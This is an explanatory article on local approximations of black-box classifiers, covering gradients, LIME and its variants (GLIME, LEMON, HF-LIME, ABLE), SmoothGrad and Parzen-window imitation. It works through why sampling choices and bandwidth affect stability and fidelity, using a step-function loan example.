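# Explaining Black-Box Predictions by Local Smoothing and by Perturbation Sampling

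## What is a local approximation of a black-box model?

Explainable artificial intelligence studies why machine-learning models give the outputs they do. Many models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, have too many parts for anyone to trace an output back to its reasons. One common approach is to leave the model unchanged and describe how it behaves near one input, using something simple enough to read, such as a straight line. This description is called a local approximation. An approximation that is accurate for one input can be wrong for another.

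A bank's model receives a loan applicant's income, debts and years in the current job, and outputs a rejection. The applicant asks why. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020) starts from this situation and assumes the hardest case, in which the person who has to reply cannot look inside the classifier. The classifier is then a black box, a model that one can query for outputs but whose internals one does not use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes black-box access, or query access, as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, internal activations and gradients. The same model can be a black box to a regulator but not to the bank's own engineers.

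A query may return a score or a hard label. A score is a number, such as a 0.8 probability that the applicant will repay, and it can change slightly when income changes slightly. A hard label is only "approve" or "reject". Labels often come from applying a threshold to a score. If the threshold is 0.5, applicants who score 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label, which doesn't show how close each was to the threshold.

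Most of the methods discussed here produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its influence on one prediction. For the rejected applicant, the numbers might be −0.4 for debts, +0.1 for income and 0 for years in job. They apply only to that applicant, and the same feature can have a different influence on another prediction. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a model to predict whether chemical compounds cause mutations, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures. One substructure, the epoxide, pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic" in almost all the non-steroid compounds that contained it, but its local influence was just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained it. Pharmacologists already knew that steroids are immune to the epoxide effect, but a single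 ranking of features for the whole dataset would not have shown this.

The attribution in that study was a gradient, which lists the slope of the score for each feature. Each slope measures how fast the score changes as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. If the probability of repayment rises by 0.004 for every extra thousand pounds of income, the income entry is 0.004. The sign of a slope gives the direction of the change, and its size gives the strength, provided the features share a common scale. Income in pounds would have a slope a thousand times smaller than income in thousands of pounds.

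Another approach is to fit a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, list linear models, decision trees and ordered lists of if-then rules as candidates. Their method, LIME, queries the black box on altered copies of the input (perturbations) and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. The two approaches are related because a gradient also defines a straight line, the tangent at the input. *ExplainReduce* (2025) treats this tangent as the simplest local surrogate.

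Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put both routes under one definition. Let f be the black box, x₀ the input, G a class of simple models, ξ a random disturbance that turns x₀ into a nearby point, and ℓ a loss that measures the mismatch between two models at that point. The local approximation is then

g* = the member g of G that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

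where E is the average over the random disturbances. They showed that eight popular methods fit this definition with a linear g, and that the eight differ only in how they choose the disturbances and how they measure the mismatch. So a model has no single local approximation at a given input. Widen the neighbourhood and the best line changes.

A kernel is the function that determines how much each nearby point counts. LIME uses exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the input and σ is the bandwidth, or width of the neighbourhood. With distances in thousands of income and σ = 5, a perturbed applicant 5 thousand away gets a weight of 0.37, and one 15 thousand away gets about 0.0001. The usual Gaussian kernel is exp(−D²/2σ²), which would give the nearer applicant a weight of 0.61. The same σ in two papers can therefore refer to neighbourhoods that differ in width by a factor of √2. There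 is also no obvious right value for σ. *Regional Explanations* (2026) counts the kernel width among LIME's heuristic choices, and a particularly awkward one when the input has many features.

### Fidelity, seed stability and input robustness

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box over a stated neighbourhood. A line may match the bank's scores well for incomes within 2 thousand of the applicant's but badly for incomes within 20 thousand, so a fidelity figure means little without the neighbourhood it was measured over.

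Seed stability is how little an explanation changes when the same input is explained again with new random samples. If one run ranks debts first and the next ranks income first for the same applicant and model, the difference comes from the random sampling. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures seed stability by running LIME repeatedly on one image and averaging the rank correlation between every pair of runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs each explanation method 50 times on every data point and estimates the spread of each feature's score.

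Input robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. For example, two applicants with nearly the same finances should get nearly the same reasons. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, formalize it as Lipschitz continuity. An explanation method is L-Lipschitz if the distance between two explanations is never more than L times the distance between their inputs, so a small L guarantees that a slight change in the input changes the explanation only slightly.

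Authors often use the word "stability" for both properties. *ABLE* (2025) defines it to cover both added noise and a new sampling seed, and the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) also includes changes to the underlying model. Distinguishing the two properties is useful because they have different remedies. Drawing more samples reduces the variation between runs, but not the variation that arises because the model's local behaviour differs from one applicant to the next. Neither property is worth much without fidelity, since a method that gave every applicant the same three numbers would be perfectly stable and robust.

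### The smoothed function

Several of the methods replace the black box by an average of its outputs around each input. In symbols,

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)],

where ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each feature. In words: shift the input by a small random amount, query the model, repeat many times and take the mean. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives two readings of the formula. One can see f_σ as a weighted average of the function over all points, with near points counting most, or as the function's typical output under a noisy input. The number is the same. When the model returns only hard labels, coded 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, f_σ has a plain meaning: it is the share of slightly altered applicants whom the bank would approve. Averaging has turned a label into a score.

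Averaging a jagged function cancels the ups and downs that are narrow compared with σ and leaves the broad trend nearly unchanged. Consider f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x), a straight line with a fine ripple on it. The ripple is never taller than 0.1, yet the gradient at a single point can be anywhere between −9 and 11. Gaussian averaging multiplies a ripple sin(kx) by exp(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.05 and k = 100, that factor is about four millionths, so the smoothed slope is 1 to three decimal places everywhere. A slow wave with k = 1 would lose about a tenth of one percent of its height.

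The bandwidth σ sets how widely f_σ averages f around each input. As σ shrinks to zero, f_σ converges to f wherever f is continuous. Liu, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Random Forests by Smoothing*, point out that very wide smoothing produces the same global average for every input, which leaves nothing local to explain. For any σ above zero, Gaussian smoothing makes every bounded measurable function infinitely differentiable, a standard fact that *A multivariate central limit theorem for Lipschitz and smooth test functions* (2018) states as a lemma. So f_σ has a gradient at every point, even where f jumps.

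### A step as the running example

The smallest case that shows why this matters has one feature:

f(x) = 1 if x exceeds 0, and 0 otherwise, explained at x = 0.5.

If x is the applicant's margin above the bank's cut-off and 1 means approval, this applicant has cleared the cut-off by half a unit. The model uses only x, so the reason for the approval is obvious. But the gradient is zero at 0.5, as it is everywhere except at 0, where it does not exist. An attribution that relied on the gradient would therefore give x no influence on the decision.

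The step represents any classifier that returns hard labels, and also tree ensembles, even though they return scores. A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests and outputs one constant for each region of the input space. A random forest averages many such trees, and Liu and colleagues stress that the result is still piecewise constant, with jumps at the boundaries between regions. A forest may therefore give an applicant a score of 0.83 and still have a gradient of zero. Liu and colleagues model the local behavior of a larger tree with a one-cut tree, which is exactly this step, because splitting a leaf amounts to fitting a one-cut tree to the data in that leaf.

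The gradient can also be zero at a peak, where the problem is easier to solve. Baehrens and colleagues describe three clusters in a row, the middle one belonging to a different class. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero, but the curvature still shows which feature matters, though not in which direction. In a flat region, the curvature is zero too. Around x = 0.5, every derivative of the step is zero, and the only evidence that x matters is on the other side of 0, half a unit away. Gaussian smoothing includes values from that side and turns the step into the cumulative curve of the Gaussian distribution, which rises at every x. A line fitted to points on both sides of 0 also rises. A line fitted only to points between 0.2 and 0.8 is flat at height 1, so it matches the step perfectly over that range but doesn't show that x matters.

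The example has only one feature, so it cannot show how a method attributes a prediction to income and debts. It isolates the difficulty of deciding how large a region around the input a method has to cover.

### Three choices behind every method

Discussions of these methods tend to run together three decisions: which function the explanation approximates, which points it uses, and what it outputs.

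A local approximation may describe the model itself or a smoothed version of it. *SmoothGrad*, by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), averages the model's gradients over copies of an image with Gaussian noise added, so it needs gradients as well as outputs. They conjectured that small-scale fluctuations in a network's gradients are essentially meaningless, but acknowledged that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map might be what the network really relies on. Later work gives the second possibility some support. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) derived a link, for images, between the graininess of the gradient map and sharp changes in the network's own function. When they trained networks with smoother activation functions, the maps became less grainy on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. If the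 graininess partly reflects the network's own function, then an explanation of the smoothed model f_σ describes a somewhat different model from the original f, a discrepancy they call the "explanation gap".

The points may be synthetic perturbations or real data. Synthetic points can be generated anywhere, but *Regional Explanations* objects that the usual sampling ignores dependencies between features. Carelessly perturbing a young applicant's file can produce a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job, and the bank's output for that impossible person will influence the explanation. Real data avoid this problem but may be sparse where they are needed. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) says that methods that query the model explain better where data are sparse, while methods that use only a labelled dataset, such as the Parzen window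 (an estimate of class probability from labelled points weighted by a kernel), still work when nobody can query the model. One can also combine the two by first querying the model for extra labels. *ITL-LIME* (2025) built LIME's neighbourhoods from real instances and found its explanations less sensitive to small input changes, with a sensitivity score of 0.77 against 1.11 for ordinary LIME in one setting.

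The explanation may be a slope, a set of regression weights or a rule. LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations) generates neighbours of the input, labels them with the black box, trains a decision tree on the labels and extracts a rule from the tree. For the step function, a good rule would be "approved because x exceeds 0". This rule gives the applicant the cut-off, which a slope cannot, but it does not measure how strongly the black box's output responds to x in a given neighbourhood.

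| Method | Function approximated | Points used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The model | The input alone | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | A smoothed version | Gaussian perturbations | Slope |
| Parzen window | A smoothed version | Labelled data | Slope |
| LIME | The model | Perturbations | Regression weights |
| LORE | The model | Generated neighbours | Rule |

Smoothing concerns the first choice, the function approximated, and sampling concerns the second, the points used, so a method can do both. SmoothGrad does both. Smilkov and colleagues wanted a Gaussian average of the gradient, but computing it directly for images was intractable, so they estimated it from random samples. A method can also smooth without sampling. Liu and colleagues, who wanted better predictions rather than explanations, smooth a forest exactly by multiplying each region's constant by the probability that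 the noisy input lands in that region. The LIME paper never mentions a smoothed function, but LIME's regression pools sampled outputs from a whole neighbourhood, and Agarwal and colleagues proved that a simplified version of LIME has the same expected output as SmoothGrad.

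## How does LIME build an explanation from perturbed samples, and why does it vary between runs?

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so a second run on the same input can produce different scores.

### The algorithm step by step

LIME first describes the input in terms a person can read, which may not be the terms the model uses. An image classifier receives three colour values per pixel, and a text classifier may receive word embeddings (lists of numbers that encode words). Ribeiro and colleagues instead divide an image into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels, and a text into words. LIME represents the input as a row of ones, one for each patch or word, and makes an altered copy by changing some of the ones to zeros, which mark those patches or words as absent. This limits what LIME can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels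 sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain.

The LIME library's default for a table such as the bank's, according to its documentation, is quartile binning, which sorts each numerical column into four bands that hold equal numbers of training records. For each of these columns, the surrogate receives only whether a perturbed applicant falls in the same band as the real one. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) turned binning off for a study of census data and points out that each coefficient then becomes a slope per standard deviation of the column.

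Binning alone changes the explanation for the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. Suppose the band edges are at −1, 0 and 1. The applicant at 0.5 is in the band from 0 to 1, where the model approves everyone. Of the other three bands, it approves everyone in one and nobody in two. With equal numbers of samples in each band and no penalty, the feature "margin between 0 and 1" gets a score of 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. So LIME shows that x matters, even though the gradient at 0.5 is zero. But the score compares the applicant's band with the other three combined, so it doesn't show that a higher margin favors approval.

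LIME then creates perturbed samples by removing features from the input. The 2016 version randomly chooses how many features to keep, then which ones. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) describes the image version as keeping or removing each superpixel with equal probability, which makes every combination equally likely. LIME can delete words from a text, but a classifier can't take an image with missing pixels, so LIME fills each removed superpixel with a reference value. Ribeiro and colleagues used grey. According to *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024), the library's default is the superpixel's mean colour.

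The explanation also depends on the reference colour. Tan and colleagues compared explanations using six references: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the mean colour. Agreement on the most important superpixel stayed below 0.7, on a scale where 1 is full agreement, even with more than 2,000 samples. Each reference defines a different set of altered images, so drawing more samples can't remove the disagreement.

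LIME then queries the black box on each perturbation z and records the output f(z). It weights the perturbation by the kernel π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) and looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here z′ is the row of ones and zeros that describes z, g(z′) is a linear combination of its entries, and Ω is a penalty on complexity. The first term is the sum of the surrogate's weighted squared errors. The explanation consists of the coefficients of the g that minimizes the objective.

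Ribeiro and colleagues chose an Ω that allows at most K non-zero coefficients. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so they select K with the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero, and then refit those K by least squares. The LIME library defaults to ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients and pulls all of them towards zero. In their tests with 5,000 samples, explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees took under 3 seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of an image network took about 10 minutes.

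LIME's explanations can be useful even when they are rough. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

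### Why two runs disagree

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that LIME's image explanations concentrate around a fixed limit as the number of samples grows, and gave a formula for that limit. Two runs with the same superpixels and settings therefore differ because each approximates the limit from a finite number of samples. Segmentation can also introduce variation, so *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* keeps it fixed and varies only the perturbations.

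Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because its weights make distant samples count for little. Tan and colleagues concluded instead that the weights, combined with the penalty, are the main cause of the noise.

If D² is the number of absent superpixels and σ = 0.25, each absent superpixel multiplies the weight by exp(−16), or about one ten-millionth. Coin tosses typically remove about half the superpixels. In an image with 20 superpixels, a perturbation that loses 10 gets a weight of exp(−160), about 10⁻⁷⁰. Perturbations that keep 19 or 20 superpixels get more weight, but only about 2 in 100,000 perturbations keep that many.

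With weights this small, the penalty dominates the fit. In the simplified case of a ridge regression with one on-off feature and no intercept, the fitted coefficient is the unpenalised one multiplied by W/(W + α), where W is the total weight of the samples in which the feature is present and α is the strength of the penalty, 1 by default. With α at 1, the coefficient shrinks by 0.1% if W is 1,000, but to about one ten-millionth of its unpenalised value if W is one ten-millionth.

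Very few samples then determine how the shrunken coefficients rank. A perturbation with three absent superpixels has about nine million times the weight of one with four. Among 2,000 perturbations of a 20-superpixel image, only two or three are expected to have three or fewer absent. Apart from the unaltered image, these supply nearly all the information in the fit, and the next run draws different ones.

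Tan and colleagues tested this diagnosis by removing the weights and the penalty one at a time. Setting every weight to 1 made LIME noticeably more stable at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. Removing the penalty but keeping the weights helped only a little, because a regression with a handful of effective samples has no well-determined solution. At σ = 1 and σ = 5, neither change made much difference. This suggests that the weights matter more than the penalty.

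However, these extreme weights depend on pairing Euclidean distance with σ = 0.25. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* gives the library's image setting as cosine distance with σ = 0.25. The cosine distance between a row of ones and the same row with half its entries set to zero is 0.29, which gives a weight of about 0.25 instead of 10⁻⁷⁰. Tan and colleagues switched to Euclidean distance, as the 2016 paper suggests for images, but kept σ at 0.25. Their diagnosis is right for that combination but doesn't apply to the library's default settings.

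Tables mostly avoid the problem as well. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, give LIME's default bandwidth for a table with n features as ¾√n. With binned columns, a perturbed applicant who differs from the real one in every column still gets a weight of 0.17 (exp(−16/9)), however many columns there are. Patel's measurements are consistent with this, although they come from unbinned columns. Patel ran LIME five times on each of 120 people, with 12 features and 5,000 perturbations per run. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, and for the typical person the top three features stayed the same. KernelSHAP, a related method that weights combinations of features by a rule from game theory, reached 0.997.

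LIME's scores can be stable even when its surrogate fits the black box poorly. Fit is usually measured by R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than predicting a constant. Patel's LIME surrogates had a median R² of 0.545. Shrestha and colleagues also object that LIME's default bandwidth for tabular data is too large for the explanation to count as local.

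### Moving the weights into the sampling

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to stop drawing perturbations that will count for nothing. Let Z be the average weight of a uniformly drawn perturbation. Then

E_uniform[π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²] = Z · E_π[(f(z) − g(z′))²],

where E_π is an average over perturbations drawn with probability proportional to their weight. Dividing LIME's whole objective by Z doesn't move its minimum. It removes the weights from the error term and turns the penalty λ into λ/Z. So one can draw from the weighted distribution directly, let every sample count equally, and aim at the same explanation.

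The new distribution is easy to sample because each absent superpixel contributes the same factor, exp(−1/σ²). The superpixels therefore remain independent, and each stays on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). Tan and colleagues call this version GLIME-Binomial. LIME's library fixes the total penalty as the number of samples n grows, so the penalty per sample, α/n, shrinks, and LIME and GLIME-Binomial approach the same weighted fit. In experiments, Tan and colleagues found that the two methods' explanations moved closer together with more samples, quickly at σ = 5. At small σ, they found it impractical to draw enough samples for them to match.

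LIME and GLIME-Binomial each have a proven bound on how many samples are enough to bring an explanation, with high probability, within a chosen distance of the one the method converges to as samples increase. Halving the allowed distance quadruples both bounds. The bounds differ mainly in how they grow with the number of superpixels, d. LIME's bound contains the factor 2⁸ᵈ, so each extra superpixel multiplies it by more than 256. GLIME-Binomial's contains d⁵, so going from 10 superpixels to 20 multiplies it by about 32. The bandwidth σ enters LIME's bound as exp(8/σ²) and GLIME-Binomial's as exp(4/σ²).

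Tan and colleagues conclude that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster. But their bounds only give sample sizes that are sufficient, so LIME's larger bound doesn't prove that it needs that many samples. The smaller bound is also impractical, since exp(4/σ²) alone is about 6 × 10²⁷ at σ = 0.25, so the evidence that a few hundred samples are enough has to come from experiments.

### The ImageNet experiments

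Tan and colleagues took one image from each of 100 classes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. They explained the predictions of two networks, ResNet18 and a small Swin Transformer, running each method with 10 random seeds on fixed superpixels. For every pair of runs, they compared the lists of the 20 highest-scoring superpixels using the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

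At σ = 0.25, LIME's index was still about 0.4 after more than 2,000 samples. An index of 0.4 means two lists of 20 superpixels share about 11, while two lists drawn at random from an image with 40 superpixels would share 10 on average. In one example, two LIME runs of 16,384 samples each had an index below 0.4. Tan and colleagues report that GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

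Of the two versions of GLIME tested, GLIME-Binomial switches superpixels on and off, while GLIME-Gauss adds Gaussian noise to the image and needs no reference value. The table lists both versions' top-20 Jaccard scores and the probability, calculated from the formula above, that GLIME-Binomial switches off a given superpixel.

| σ | Chance that a superpixel is off | GLIME-Binomial, 128 samples | GLIME-Binomial, 1,024 samples | GLIME-Gauss, 1,024 samples |
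|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.910 |

The near-perfect scores in the first row are weak evidence of stability. Even for an image with 84 superpixels, 400 GLIME-Binomial samples would involve 33,600 decisions to keep or remove a patch, with an expected total of 0.004 removals. A typical run therefore queries the network 400 times on the unaltered photograph. A ridge regression on identical images gives every superpixel the same coefficient, and a fixed rule for breaking ties would then return the same list every time. At σ = 0.5, where the samples contain real alterations, the index drops to between 0.6 and 0.77. Tan and colleagues still found GLIME-Binomial more stable than LIME at every bandwidth, so the change in sampling does help, but the figure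 of 200 to 400 samples at σ = 0.25 isn't good evidence for it. GLIME-Gauss avoids this problem because every one of its samples differs from the original.

LIME's fit was also poor. With 2,048 samples, its R² was close to zero at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, which means the surrogate was nearly constant. GLIME's versions generally scored higher. Tan and colleagues attribute part of this to where the samples lie. On ImageNet, LIME's perturbations were typically about 0.7 times the length of the image vector away from the original image, so even with weights they provided little information about its immediate surroundings.

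A small human study compared LIME and GLIME, with 10 participants in each of its two parts. For images the network had classified correctly, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each explanation matched their own understanding. LIME averaged 2.96 and GLIME 3.37, with GLIME ahead on seven of ten images. For misclassified images, participants rated how much each explanation helped them see what had gone wrong. LIME averaged 2.33 and GLIME 3.42, with GLIME ahead on all ten images. The second difference is large for such a small study, but both ratings measure how convincing people find an explanation, and a convincing explanation can misdescribe the network.

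### Less noise, or a different target?

Many later variants are presented as more stable or faithful than LIME. Some estimate the same quantity as LIME with less noise, and others estimate a different quantity. An experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) gives an idea of how much sampling noise and the choice of quantity can each matter. Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in census data by fitting LIME's regression to 1,500 samples drawn from each person's 150 nearest real records. Drawing a second set of samples from the same records changed the top-ranked feature in 8% of cases, while replacing the real records with LIME's own synthetic sampler changed it in 90%.

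The two samplers draw from different neighbourhoods, so the 90% isn't due to the random seed. The samplers differ in scale and in how they combine features, and Burger doesn't claim to know which difference is responsible. An anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of LIME's perturbations as unusual, compared with 10.1% of unseen real records. Burger also shuffled the columns of the nearby records, which kept each feature's values but broke the links between features. This changed the top feature in 16% to 20% of cases but had little effect on the surrogate's error on other real people, so a good fit doesn't show which of two explanations to believe.

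The simplest way to reduce noise without changing the target is to draw more samples. Tan and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses a hypothesis test to decide how many are enough, but it takes a lot of computing time. GLIME-Binomial also keeps the target, since it converges to the same explanation as LIME as the number of samples grows. GLIME-Gauss changes the target. It measures how the output responds to small noise in the pixels instead of to the removal of whole patches, which makes it a close relative of C-LIME, the simplified LIME with Gaussian samples.

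For numerical tabular data, *LEMON* (Collaris, Gajane and colleagues, 2023) draws samples where the kernel weights are high. It addresses LIME's loss of robustness and faithfulness when there are many features. The method picks a random direction from the input and then a random distance along it, with probabilities set so that the points follow the kernel and all count equally. This wastes fewer samples on points with little weight, but it also changes the neighbourhood being explained. LIME's effective neighbourhood is its sampling distribution multiplied by the kernel, whereas LEMON's is the kernel alone. The two agree only where LIME's sampling density is roughly flat.

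Shrestha and colleagues' method, HF-LIME, keeps LEMON's sampling but replaces its linear model with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which join straight pieces at bends that the algorithm chooses. They tested it on five datasets, three kinds of black box and six bandwidths, measuring the root mean square error over 50,000 fresh samples around each input. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's and 65% lower than LIME's. The fresh samples came from LEMON's distribution, which favours LEMON and HF-LIME because both train on it. The comparison between those two is fairer, and it measures how much the bends reduce the error.

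But a better fit doesn't always give a better attribution. In the running example, MARS could follow the step closely with a line that is flat at 0, rises steeply near the cut-off and is flat again at 1. HF-LIME scores a feature by aggregating the coefficients of its pieces. The bend where the line starts to rise has a positive coefficient, and the bend where it levels off has an equal negative one. A plain sum would therefore give x a score of zero, even though the surrogate fits the step almost perfectly.

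Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, also change the surrogate. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the perturbations, convert it into an equivalent neural network, soften its yes-or-no splits and then adjust the network by gradient descent. Its R² was higher than that of linear LIME on seven of eight datasets, rising from 0.297 to 0.960 on California house prices. Explanations were less stable across random seeds on all eight. The drop was usually small, but on images of handwritten digits the average similarity between runs fell from 0.980 to 0.816. They suggest that the extra variation can raise the chance of finding a more insightful explanation, but this is little help to someone who runs the method once and can't tell whether they got one.

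*ABLE* moves the samples to the model's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. It draws 150 points close to the input and applies an adversarial attack to each, searching for the smallest change that flips the prediction. A second attack flips it back. The resulting pairs lie just on either side of the boundary, and a logistic regression fitted to them gives the feature scores. For the applicant at 0.5, whose close neighbours are all approvals, ABLE would push those neighbours across 0 and back, and its regression would rise steeply there. The scores describe what separates the applicant from the nearest different decision, which rejected applicants often want to know, but ABLE doesn't estimate LIME's coefficients more precisely.

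Across 18 neural networks trained on six datasets, ABLE's four variants had average R² values between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with 0.50 for both LIME and GLIME. Each baseline was scored on its own neighbourhood, so the gap partly reflects different test points. Three of the four variants also need the model's gradients. The fourth uses only queries, and its advantage over the baselines is in fidelity, with an R² of 0.831. When the researchers added slight noise to the input and compared the top five features before and after, this variant's Jaccard index was 0.901, about the same as GLIME's 0.903 and slightly above LIME's 0.878.

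Generative models need a further change because they output text or images instead of a score. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, a master's thesis by Dehghani (2025), adapts a LIME variant called SMILE to these models. The adapted method, gSMILE, alters the wording of a prompt, submits each version and measures how far the output moves from the original, using the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. A linear regression, weighted by how similar each altered prompt is to the original, then gives every word a score. In tests with an image editor, scenes were snowy when the prompt kept the word "snowing" and not otherwise.

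Dehghani reports stable attributions that match human judgement for several language models and image editors, but the fidelity figures for the language models come from a single prompt, "What is the meaning of life?". Unlike LIME coefficients, which indicate whether a feature moves the prediction towards or away from a class, gSMILE scores are based on distances and have no direction. A high score therefore shows that a word changes the output a great deal, but not in what way.

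## Can a classifier be smoothed without generating perturbations?

LIME and its variants build a neighbourhood from altered copies of the input, but an older method uses existing data. Baehrens and colleagues posted it in 2009, seven years before LIME, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2010. The method builds a smooth imitation of the classifier and takes the gradient of that imitation, so it works even for classifiers that return only hard labels and therefore have no useful gradient.

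To build the imitation, one gathers data points, such as past loan applications, and asks the black box to label each of them. The labels are the classifier's own, including its mistakes, since the aim is to explain the classifier and not the truth. A Parzen window then turns the labels into probabilities. The estimated probability of class c at a point x is

p(c | x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ) over the points labelled c, divided by Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all points,

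where k(z) = exp(−|z|²/2σ²). In words, it is the share of the total weight around x that belongs to points labelled c. To choose σ, Baehrens and colleagues count the test points on which the imitation and the classifier give different labels, and keep the σ with the fewest. The explanation is the gradient of the estimated probability at the input. They use the probability of leaving the predicted class, so a positive entry in their version means that raising the feature makes the current label less likely. The example below uses the probability of approval instead, which only reverses the sign for an approved applicant.

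In the step function example, the applicant is at x = 0.5. If the bank has four past applicants on file, at −2, −1, 1 and 2, the classifier rejects the two below 0 and approves the two above it. With σ = 1, their weights are 0.04, 0.32, 0.88 and 0.32, which add up to 1.58 before rounding. The approved applicants account for 1.21 of that, so the estimated probability of approval is 0.77.

The gradient formula in the paper can be rearranged into a form that is easier to read:

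slope = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/σ²,

where m₁ is the weighted average position of the approved points and m₀ that of the rejected ones. Here m₁ is 1.27 and m₀ is −1.12, so the slope is 0.766 × 0.234 × 2.39 = 0.43. A higher margin favours approval, which the gradient of the step itself could not show.

| σ | Estimated probability of approval at 0.5 | Slope at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.000004 |
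| 1 | 0.766 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.504 | 0.007 |

These three bandwidths tie under the rule for choosing σ. Because the four points are symmetrical, the estimated probability crosses 0.5 exactly at 0 for any σ, so every imitation gives the same labels as the classifier. Yet the largest slope is more than 100,000 times the smallest. Real data are rarely this symmetrical, but the rule still chooses σ by comparing labels, even though the explanation is a slope.

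A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that compares an input with stored training examples, returns a score that can be differentiated, but Baehrens and colleagues show why the resulting slope can mislead. With a Gaussian kernel, the score drifts back towards zero far from the training data. At a point well beyond the positive cluster, the score therefore increases towards the negative class, as if moving that way would make the point more positive. In their one-dimensional example, the class probability doesn't have this defect.

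### Flowers, digits and molecules

Baehrens and colleagues tested the imitation on 150 iris flowers from three species, with four measurements each. The task was to separate *Iris versicolor* from the other two species. Their classifier labelled each flower from its four nearest neighbours among 100 training flowers, and it got 8% of the 50 test flowers wrong. The best imitation had σ = 0.26 and a fitting error of 3%. Its explanations were that *Iris setosa* is not *versicolor* because its petals are smaller, and that *Iris virginica* is not *versicolor* because its petals are larger, a difference that a single global score for petal size could not have shown.

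The other test used an SVM trained on 100 images of 16 × 16 pixels to separate handwritten twos from eights. The SVM mislabelled 5% of the 100 test images, and the imitation, with σ at about 10, disagreed with it on 2% of them. Each explanation was an image showing where to add or remove ink to change the label. The researchers then altered the digits in equal steps in the directions given by the explanations. Some twos turned into recognisable eights, but some eights never became twos, probably because they lay deep inside the cluster of eights. The explanations were also less pronounced on test images than on training images.

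They judged these explanations by eye. The 3% and 2% figures measure how often the labels differed, so they don't show that the slopes were right, and a hard-label classifier has no informative slopes to compare them with.

The paper's strongest evidence comes from its mutagenicity study, which didn't use an imitation of the classifier. The classifier was a Gaussian process, which outputs a smooth probability, so Baehrens and colleagues could calculate its gradient exactly. They ranked 142 molecular substructures by their average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations came near the top, and the five known to suppress them ranked 138th on average. This supports using gradients to explain a smooth model, but it isn't evidence for the Parzen window.

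A single outlier can distort the model and change the exact gradients nearby, so Baehrens and colleagues proposed averaging the gradients over a small cube around the input. SmoothGrad later did something similar for image networks, with Gaussian noise instead of a cube.

### Where the imitation breaks down

In the middle of a class region, the explanation can be a list of zeros. If this happens because the probability peaks there, as in the example of three clusters in a row, the curvature still identifies the relevant feature. Baehrens and colleagues compute the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the probability of leaving the class. They then take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which that probability curves upwards most. If the region is flat, the practical remedy is a wider window.

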